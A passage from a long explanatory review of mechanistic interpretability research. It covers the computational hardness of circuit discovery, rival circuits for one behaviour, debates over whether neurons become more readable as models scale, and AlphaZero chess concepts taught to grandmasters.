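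The other reply is that a trained network is not an arbitrary program. Designers of hash functions try to remove every regularity that would let someone predict the output, whereas training tends to create regularities. It lowers the model's error in small steps, and the model can do well on new text only if some of what it learned from old text still applies. Sharkey and colleagues describe the idea that generalisation comes from shared computation as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. They mention a small transformer that learned addition in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Researchers later worked out that it used a method based on Fourier transforms. If Cammarata is right that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models, the case that trained networks have this kind of structure is far stronger.

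This is a good reason to expect some structure in a trained network, but it doesn't settle how much of the network the structure covers or whether people can describe it briefly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formulate a conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", that they think must be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. Observing and repeating a computation can't establish that conjecture in advance, so in the optimistic argument it has to come from premise 2.

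### How hard it is to find a circuit

A short explanation might exist and still take too long to find. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) made this point about neuroscience, arguing that studying brain circuits would remain computationally difficult even without the usual obstacles. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved similar results for artificial networks made only of MLP layers.

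One problem that Adolfi and colleagues study is how to find, given a network *M*, an input *x* and a limit *u*, a circuit *C* with at most *u* neurons such that *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*) when the other neurons are removed. A network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try. They show that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed circuit is quick to check by running it once on *x*, but no known method finds one in reasonable time for every network. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

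If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is thought to be harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is then hard, because a disagreement on any single input would refute it. This formalizes the gap between explaining one run and explaining all of them. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Finding a small set of neurons to ablate or patch is hard in the same sense.

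Some useful questions are easy to answer, though. To find neurons that respond to a concept, an investigator runs the network on examples with and without it and compares activations. An investigator can also quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it can't lose without changing that output. The investigator puts the neurons in a list and deletes them from the end. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some point deleting one more neuron makes the output wrong. Repeatedly halving the range to search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the circuit left at that point may include any number of neurons that do nothing. ACDC, a widely used automated method, goes through a network's connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely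 changes the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues think that when ACDC succeeds, it does so because it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

These are worst-case results. They show that no efficient method works on every network someone could build, assuming that the standard beliefs about complexity are correct. They don't show that the networks people train are among the hard cases, and software routinely solves large practical instances of other NP-complete problems. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks may have helpful structure, although they think the evidence so far points the other way. The theorems therefore remove any guarantee that more computing power will be enough, but it may still be enough for the networks people train.

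*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) recovers part of what the theorems put in doubt. It uses verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full model's output for every input in a small region, such as all slight alterations of an image. Circuits that researchers had tested only on samples could fail under tiny changes to the input. However, the experiments used standard vision models, which are far smaller than current language models, and the proofs cover only small regions around some images.

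### More than one explanation

The toy network that Hadad and colleagues use to define minimal circuits also shows how a network can have more than one correct explanation. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts that compute the following:

*v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *x*₁, *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *v*₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1", so combining a value with itself gives 0. The network combines all six parts with ⊕, most of them cancel, and the output is always *x*₂. The part *v*₁ alone gives the same output, and so do *v*₂ and *v*₄ together, because *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ = *x*₂. These two circuits share no parts and both match the network on every input, so testing their outputs can't give us a reason to prefer one over the other. Ablation can also mislead. In the circuit made of *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃, removing any one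 part breaks the circuit, but removing *v*₂ and *v*₃ together leaves its output unchanged.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues found something similar in small networks they trained on toy tasks. They listed every candidate explanation and found that several different circuits could satisfy the field's current criteria at once. A single circuit could also have more than one interpretation. For example, a unit whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high computes AND if high means "true" and OR if high means "false". Its activations alone don't determine which interpretation is right.

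Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the same task in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. For each circuit, they kept a small share of the roughly 32,500 connections between the model's components and set the rest to zero. After finding one working circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing its connections. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. A circuit of three connections got 86.7 per cent right. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent.

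Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that such alternatives should be expected. It assumes that the connections' individual contributions to the final scores add up approximately linearly. Under that assumption, a large network has so many subsets of connections that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same total. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference between those totals doesn't change the answer.

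The number of rival circuits also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that when circuits only had to choose the correct one of two names, the least similar circuits shared 6.4 per cent of their combined connections. When the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the figure rose to 34 per cent. They attribute the increase to connections that serve the model's output in general. Whatever the reason, the stricter standard of faithfulness allowed less variation among circuits but did not eliminate it.

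Circuits that look different may also be versions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small models for a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections but worked about equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the performance. The practical advice is to repeat the search several times and keep the connections that most runs select.

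*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for some other tasks. Circuits from different variants of one task can do badly on each other's examples, which suggests that the model handles the variants by different mechanisms. An investigator with the weights can tell these situations apart by running each circuit on the other's inputs, if they think of the right variants to compare.

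## Whether a network's parts stay readable as models grow

Premise 2 is that the parts of present networks have short descriptions, and that this will stay true when models outperform people. The best-known guess about the second claim is a curve that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah drew for a talk in about 2017. Evan Hubinger described the curve in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He wrote the post after much discussion with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

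The curve plots how readable a model is against how strong it is. It starts high because people can follow very simple models, such as a linear regression, where a single coefficient shows what each input does. The curve then dips. Olah's theory was that middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Stronger models can express the real concepts, and the curve climbs again until about human level. After that, Olah expected it to fall as models moved to concepts that are still crisp but "now quite alien".

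On this view, interpretability works best when models are about as capable as people, but only briefly after that. Hubinger thought that would still be useful if AI improves gradually. He also suspected that the curve drops at the end only because it describes a human reading without help. For an "amplified overseer", roughly a person helped by AI systems, readability might level off or even keep rising. The forecast would then hold, but only if premises 3 and 4 are also true.

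The evidence that neurons become more readable as models get stronger came from a comparison of two image classifiers. InceptionV1 is stronger than the older AlexNet, and people who looked through the neurons of both found InceptionV1's easier to understand.

### Doubts about the valley

The dip became known as the valley of confused abstractions. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that language models have one. The forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* quotes him pointing out that tiny image models are very hard to interpret while tiny transformers are fairly easy. A commenter who had found a small modular-addition model very clean guessed that this is because tokens are discrete, which may favour tidy, logical algorithms, whereas an image model has to spend many of its parameters turning pixels into something meaningful.

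In the comments, Olah asked people not to take the graph too seriously, though he did think there was some trend behind it. His impression, which he said was not systematic, was that among models that read handwritten digits, one without a hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional models are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He also listed several alternatives to his original explanation. Weaker models may have overfitted, memorising quirks of a small dataset, or the later models may have less superposition. The pattern may also be peculiar to vision.

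The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If concepts are confused because models lack capacity, larger models should have clearer ones. But if overfitting causes the confusion, clarity depends on the data, and a very large model trained on too little data could have very confused concepts.

The horizontal axis is also a problem because it treats strength as one quantity, with human level at a single point. The post notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already superhuman in some respects and so was hard to place. The concepts inside a model can be just as uneven. One network might have an ordinary concept of a comma, a muddled concept of irony, and a concept for some regularity in web text that no person has noticed, so the network as a whole can't be placed before or after the peak. "Readable up to human level" therefore doesn't define a safe range of models, and investigators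 have to ask about each concept, or at least each task, separately.

Another commenter proposed changing the vertical axis. Perhaps the number of abilities people can explain keeps rising as models improve, while the share they can explain falls towards zero.

### A second look at the classic examples

Cammarata worked with Olah on the early studies of InceptionV1 and came away pessimistic. He reverses that view in an October 2026 essay, mostly by reexamining the old evidence.

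If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network could have overlapped its features in many ways that work about equally well, so an investigator learns almost nothing from finding that a neuron responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata thinks that researchers, himself included, saw this arbitrary overlap where there was none.

The cat-and-car neuron is one of his cases. He now believes it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's interview with him.

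Another is a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, the original example of the phenomenon. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread out into a set of dog neurons in the next. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. But Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, so storing "car" there would serve no purpose. He says he never saw another such circuit, and he knows of no other published one with the right structure.

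The reinterpretation is a stronger argument against the examples than against the hypothesis. Toy networks with two neurons and three features still overlap those features, but a well-known reason to think that InceptionV1 did the same no longer holds.

Cammarata explains polysemantic neurons by a pattern he calls recursive generalization, rather than by superposition. For example, a neuron in training first detects the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron may call it polysemantic because they missed the step that connects "iy" to "do it yourself". Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find through training. He found that they gradually expanded to detect related features, each a reasonable step from the last.

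If he is right, an investigator can find a reason for a neuron's contents, but the description may still be long. A long enough chain of reasonable steps can produce any set of contents, and anyone predicting what the neuron does next still needs the whole list.

Cammarata's experiment on architecture is better evidence. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He blames design problems that made the later layers overflow, and says weak interpretability tools made matters worse. Engineers have since improved how they build deep networks, for reasons unrelated to readability. When he applied those improvements without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly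 legible. The small ones have coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. In larger versions, that neuron splits into neurons for specific cars.

These results undercut Olah's explanation of the valley, which was that models without enough room fall back on confused concepts, because the small models here use coarse ones instead. InceptionV1 was the clear model in the comparison with AlexNet, yet its design made its last layer nearly unreadable. The valley may be due as much to how people built image networks in the early 2010s as to how strong the networks were. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and it concerns one family of image classifiers, but it rests on a controlled comparison, which the original curve lacked.

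### Ninety per cent of what?

The numbers appear to change enormously for language models. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers had a person score the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, which required a short explanation written by GPT-4 to capture more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* puts the count at 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

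Cammarata now estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and his team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole.)

He acknowledges that these figures are rough, because they depend heavily on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, the Donald Trump neuron also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and the Titanic neuron fires weakly for steam engines and voyages in general.

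How the auditor sets the cut-off also matters. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, and 99 per cent of the time it stays below 0.5. The top 1 per cent of activations then includes some only a twentieth as strong as the highest. If the auditor instead examines only activations above half the maximum, every example will be above 5, and the neuron will probably look much more consistent.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one function, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. The tools can also make a neuron seem to have more functions than it does. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions, but often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

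When Cammarata looked more closely at small sets of neurons and considered only their strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures. He once removed the overall score from the essay, but put a rough number back because early reviewers felt lost without one.

The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable. The 2023 project tested whether a written explanation could predict most of a neuron's activity. The 2026 audit tested whether a neuron has a main theme, which is an easier standard to meet, and it used better tools on a much newer model. Some of the improvement is surely real, but these two figures don't show how much.

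Counts of this kind may also include spurious explanations, because people are good at finding a link between any two things, such as a V shape shared by cats and cars. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to emotion. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect similar cases in AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative. Here, that would mean running the same audit on an untrained network and reporting how many of its neurons pass.

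The Goodfire team has partial answers. The neurons Cammarata has followed through training have a history that those in a random network lack. In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with random directions in the model. They test their written descriptions of the neurons on passages of text, and a description of noise should fail this test.

Outside Goodfire, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar view by another route. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. Their "John" neuron fires in unrelated contexts but adds the same name in both. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This helps with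 coverage because a description written for one layer doesn't have to be translated for the next.

### How many neurons a model needs

Most neurons are weakly active most of the time, and weak activations are harder to describe than strong ones. Investigators can leave the weak activations out if the model barely uses them.

Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the experts the router chooses contain 4,096 neurons per layer. The researchers kept the 320 most strongly active and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent. Starting from a loss of 2.0 nats, a rise of that size would lower the typical probability the model gives the correct token from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

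That's a small degradation on average. But the same average could come from slightly worse predictions on every token or much worse predictions on a few, and those few might be the tokens where the model was doing something difficult.

To find what a neuron's strong activations have in common, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later components use it. They then group activations mainly by how they work, rather than by whether the texts look alike. Each group is a mode, such as the Colorado neuron's rare mode for "Tornado". Most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron's influence is concentrated in its extreme activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which are also the ones the team can describe most precisely.

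The paper acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic, but claims that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions. This claim is more modest than the title of the October essay, and easier to believe.

All of its sparsity figures come from a single model, though. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai extended the measurement to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 per cent and asked how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Within each family of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, the share falls as the models get bigger. In Google's Gemma 3 it goes from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons, so the number that it needs goes up about twentyfold. The other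 dense families show the same pattern, less dramatically:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

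Both trends are real. The falling share is good news if keeping pace means coverage, but the count matters more if it means comprehension. Someone reading one description a minute, forty hours a week, would need about six weeks to get through the neurons that the smallest Gemma uses on one token, and more than two years for the largest.

That overstates the work in one respect, because these are the neurons needed to keep predictions intact in general. Explaining why the model chose one word over another can take far fewer. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful.

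inneratom-ai also questions how much of the neurons' apparent selectivity comes from the neurons themselves. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which experts process each token. If it sent only legal text to one expert, the neurons there would look specialized in law whatever they computed. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective only when measured on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, they replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't repeated this on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the objection may not apply there.

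The 92.2 per cent figure excludes a shared expert that is active on every token, which Goodfire left untouched. With it included, the same procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12 per cent for the same loss.

### The reception of the essay

Some readers called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports much less enthusiastic remarks from several prominent researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay would give the public too optimistic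 a view of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

Potts made his first complaint before the companion paper published its measurements, so it has less force now. His second still holds, and Hilton's figure is one way to quantify it. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a neuron can have a clear theme, and so count among the 90 per cent, even if nobody knows how strongly it will fire in a given context or how thousands of later neurons use its output.

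Nanda's reaction fits a decision his team had already made. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his colleagues announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems where they could measure progress directly. Cleaner neurons are therefore useful to the team but not essential.

Cammarata has replied that some people took his claims too far. He said that the good news has limits, that it is not a full solution, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

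### From readable neurons to a whole computation

Premise 2, that the computation divides into describable parts, is most open to challenge when it comes to how the parts combine, because describing each part is not enough to describe the whole computation.

Every step of SHA-256 is simple, but the whole function has no useful explanation. Neural networks can be easier to understand, because some of their neurons can be described in terms of the input. For example, "fires on Colorado" relates a neuron to the text the model is reading, so it sums up everything the earlier layers did to produce that activation. No bit halfway through SHA-256 has a comparable description in terms of the original file. Readable neurons in the middle of a network are therefore evidence that its computation, unlike a hash function's, has intermediate results that make sense to people.

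Labels for individual neurons don't explain how the neurons' outputs combine. Suppose a chess program has a neuron for an exposed king, another for an open file, and a few hundred more that are just as clear. It plays a quiet rook move because that move's weighted total is slightly higher than the totals for the alternatives. A grandmaster could agree with every label and still not understand the move, because the program's judgement is in the weights between the neurons. In a network with 286,000 active neurons, there are about 40 billion pairs to consider.

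Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with the Goodfire team about neurons but still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, at least in models close to full capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and that the residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. Her position is consistent because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons can store two features if one computes their sum and the other their difference. Both neurons then respond to both features, but this isn't superposition because there are no more features than neurons.

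If Linsefors is right, the signals between neurons overlap even when each neuron is readable. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 1.4 per cent. A neuron that writes "Colorado" into a crowded residual stream will slightly affect many later neurons unrelated to Colorado. These effects come from interference weights, which Olah and colleagues at Anthropic regard as the central obstacle to a global analysis, one that covers all inputs. Readable neurons would help explain a single run but leave most of that obstacle in place.

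Neurons are also only one kind of part, and the attention steps have none. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will be enough. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects to need different methods for attention and for the residual stream.

Some concepts may not divide into separate parts. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* reviews evidence that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in loops, and the years of history along a smooth curve. "Tuesday" is then a position on a loop, and what matters is that it lies between Monday and Wednesday. A list of the neurons that fire on Tuesday could be accurate in every entry without showing that the days form a loop.

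Researchers don't agree on what the units larger than neurons are, though the boundaries between neurons themselves are clear. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to explain how training selects some circuits over others. He concluded that the real problem was how to tell one circuit from another, which he had assumed was an implementation detail.

Partial understanding can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons, chosen by what they respond to and what they add, for practical safety work. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that had been fine-tuned into models. A readable neuron is much more useful to an auditor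 deciding where to look than to one who has to certify that there is nothing left to find.

### From today's models to stronger ones

The forecast in premise 2 is based on a trend across model sizes. Cammarata says his team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from China. Together with the results from image models spanning a 300-fold range in size, this makes it unlikely that neurons become unreadable just because there are more of them.

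However, a larger model isn't necessarily a more capable one. The image models all learned from the same training data, so the larger ones had more capacity but no new subject matter, and it makes sense that they split "car" into kinds of car. A model that had to find regularities people have missed would be under a different pressure. Language models are a better test, since the strongest now outperform people at many tasks. But a general audit of their neurons mostly samples those that handle ordinary text, and even a very capable model needs many of these. If 90 per cent of a model's neurons were readable, a superhuman ability could still depend entirely on the other 10 per cent.

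The most capable models are also closed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of Goodfire's techniques to transfer to them, but says nobody outside the companies knows because the architectures are secret. A shift to fully recurrent designs, which feed their own internal states back in, might break the techniques. Architectural changes made InceptionV1 readable by accident, and later changes could undo that just as accidentally.

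testingthewaters also goes back to what interpretability was for. Researchers hoped to anticipate problematic behaviour in situations that nobody had tested, including in models that nobody had yet built. The Goodfire results describe how neurons behave on the text that the researchers ran through the model. The "diy" neuron had one more meaning at the end of training than it had in the middle, and a description written in the middle would have been correct and out of date.

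None of this bears much on the last part of Olah's curve, where concepts stay crisp and become alien. An alien concept could be among the 2 to 4 per cent of poles that Goodfire doesn't yet understand. If so, researchers should hold the thresholds fixed and check whether that share grows from one generation of models to the next. It would be worse if the concept already had a misleading label. Suppose a neuron responds to a property of chess positions that no player knows about, and the property usually occurs when the black king is exposed. An auditor who looks at the neuron's strongest activations will label it "exposed king" and count it as readable.

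## Concepts that no person has

A property of chess positions that no player has noticed might be easy to explain once someone finds it, or it might be impossible for anyone to understand. The term "alien concept" covers both possibilities, and it doesn't distinguish between three quite different cases.

In the mildest case, the concept is a new combination of familiar ones. A chess program might learn that a queen is worth giving up when the enemy king has a loosened pawn in front of it and the centre is locked. Any club player understands each of those parts, even if nobody has combined them before. Other concepts have no name and are hard to describe, but experts can learn them from examples, much as a radiologist may learn to spot a tumour without being able to explain how. Some concepts may be impossible for any person to learn. A rule that adds up four thousand conditions, each of which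 matters a little, is a candidate, because nobody could apply it in their head even with the full list in front of them.

People who read a written description of a new combination should be able to sort fresh examples correctly. For an unnamed concept, descriptions will fail but practice will help, so people who study examples of it should do better than people who spend the same time on unrelated examples. No experiment can prove that a concept is unlearnable. The strongest evidence would be another AI system learning it from a set of examples while experts with the same examples, good teaching and plenty of time still do no better than chance. Failure after one afternoon would be much weaker evidence, since even learnable subjects such as calculus take most people far longer.

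Premise 2 can still hold if a model combines concepts in new ways or uses concepts that have no name, though descriptions would have to be longer and people would need more teaching. Concepts that people can't learn would limit how much they could understand, but people might still benefit from those concepts, as they do when a computer checks an AI-written proof that nobody has understood.

### Finding a concept without knowing what it is

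AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) shows that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) reports that the early layers of a transformer that plays at grandmaster level encode ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but that accuracy falls to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. The paper calls the deeper representations alien, but the drop shows only that familiar concepts are harder to read there, not that the layers contain unfamiliar ones. Layers near the output may encode less about the centre because the model has already used that information and is now selecting a move.

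Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the unfamiliar concepts directly and then tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero chooses its moves with a network, which judges positions, and a search, which uses the network to play out many continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers recorded one layer's activations at each step of these lines and looked for a vector *v* that separates them:

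minimise Σ|*v*ᵢ| subject to *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and an inferior one, and *v*·*z* is a weighted sum that measures how strongly the concept is present. Minimising the total size of the weights leaves most of them at zero, which removes irrelevant activations. A vector of zeros would meet the condition as written, so the method also needs some margin. The resulting vector represents whatever the plan increases and the inferior lines don't. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

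They had some evidence that AlphaZero had concepts that were new to people. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and grandmasters' games 7,857. The raw positions showed no such gap. To focus on advanced ideas, they then chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

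### The two filters

Many of the vectors found this way will represent ideas people already have or quirks of a single position, so Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that passed tests of teachability and novelty.

The pupil in the teachability test was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished program in less than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained one copy to imitate the finished program on some of those examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copies trained on a concept improved much more. In about fifty passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. They did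 better even on random positions than the copies trained on random positions, so some of what they learned was not specific to the concept.

The researchers tested each concept for novelty by trying to rebuild its vector from the main directions in grandmasters' games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. A concept can pass this test because grandmasters seldom play it, even if they know about it.

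### Four grandmasters

The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

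| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because results this mixed imply at least 0.3 across concepts. Even so, luck alone would rarely produce a gain this large.

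It's harder to say what the players learned. They may have absorbed the particular concepts, or they may only have realised that the answers in this study tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves routinely. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have settled the question. The study included that comparison for the AI pupils but not for the grandmasters, which is understandable given that they were world champions.

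One of the puzzles shows what these concepts are like. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moves it further along the diagonal, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had in mind. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice because Black's pawn has moved, and would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square. The grandmaster improved from zero out of four to two out of four on this concept.

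Players have been provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens for centuries, so this looks like a new combination of familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts in general often combine known ideas in ways that break the usual principles. When they mapped this concept against known ones, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common, which would be normal for a concept that has no name. The study can't show whether this is a new combination or a concept with no name, because the players learned only from examples. If another group had read a written description instead and done as well, the case for a new combination would be strong.

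### What the filters left out

Grandmasters saw only concepts that the AI pupil could learn from examples. The concepts it couldn't learn are also the most likely to be beyond people, so filtering them out removed much of the evidence that could have counted against the method. The results show that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are probably teachable, but they can't show what share are, and a safety argument would depend on that share.

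The choice of pupil eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, and the novelty test then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, so about 17 or 18 in every thousand survived. The paper attributes the first figure to the rule for choosing a pupil, which required an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the finished one. It gives no separate count of concepts that a pupil tried and failed to learn, so the figure does not show that 97.6 per cent of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

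An earlier AlphaZero is also a poor proxy for a person. It represents the board the same way as its successor, so it might easily learn things that no player could, but it lacks the general knowledge that might help a player learn concepts the model can't. The search covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction with few non-zero weights. At least one of the five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve might be unlearnable, but four puzzles per concept and a fixed time limit aren't enough to establish this.

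### New words for machine concepts

Whatever the grandmasters learned still has no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for machine concepts. They concede that existing words could probably describe any concept at sufficient length, but point out how impractical it would be to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". Words can also be combined, as in "houseboat". And if researchers call a neuron "sentiment", they'll tend to assume that it matches the human idea, whereas an invented label reminds them that it may not. This might prevent errors like the mistaken "exposed king" label.

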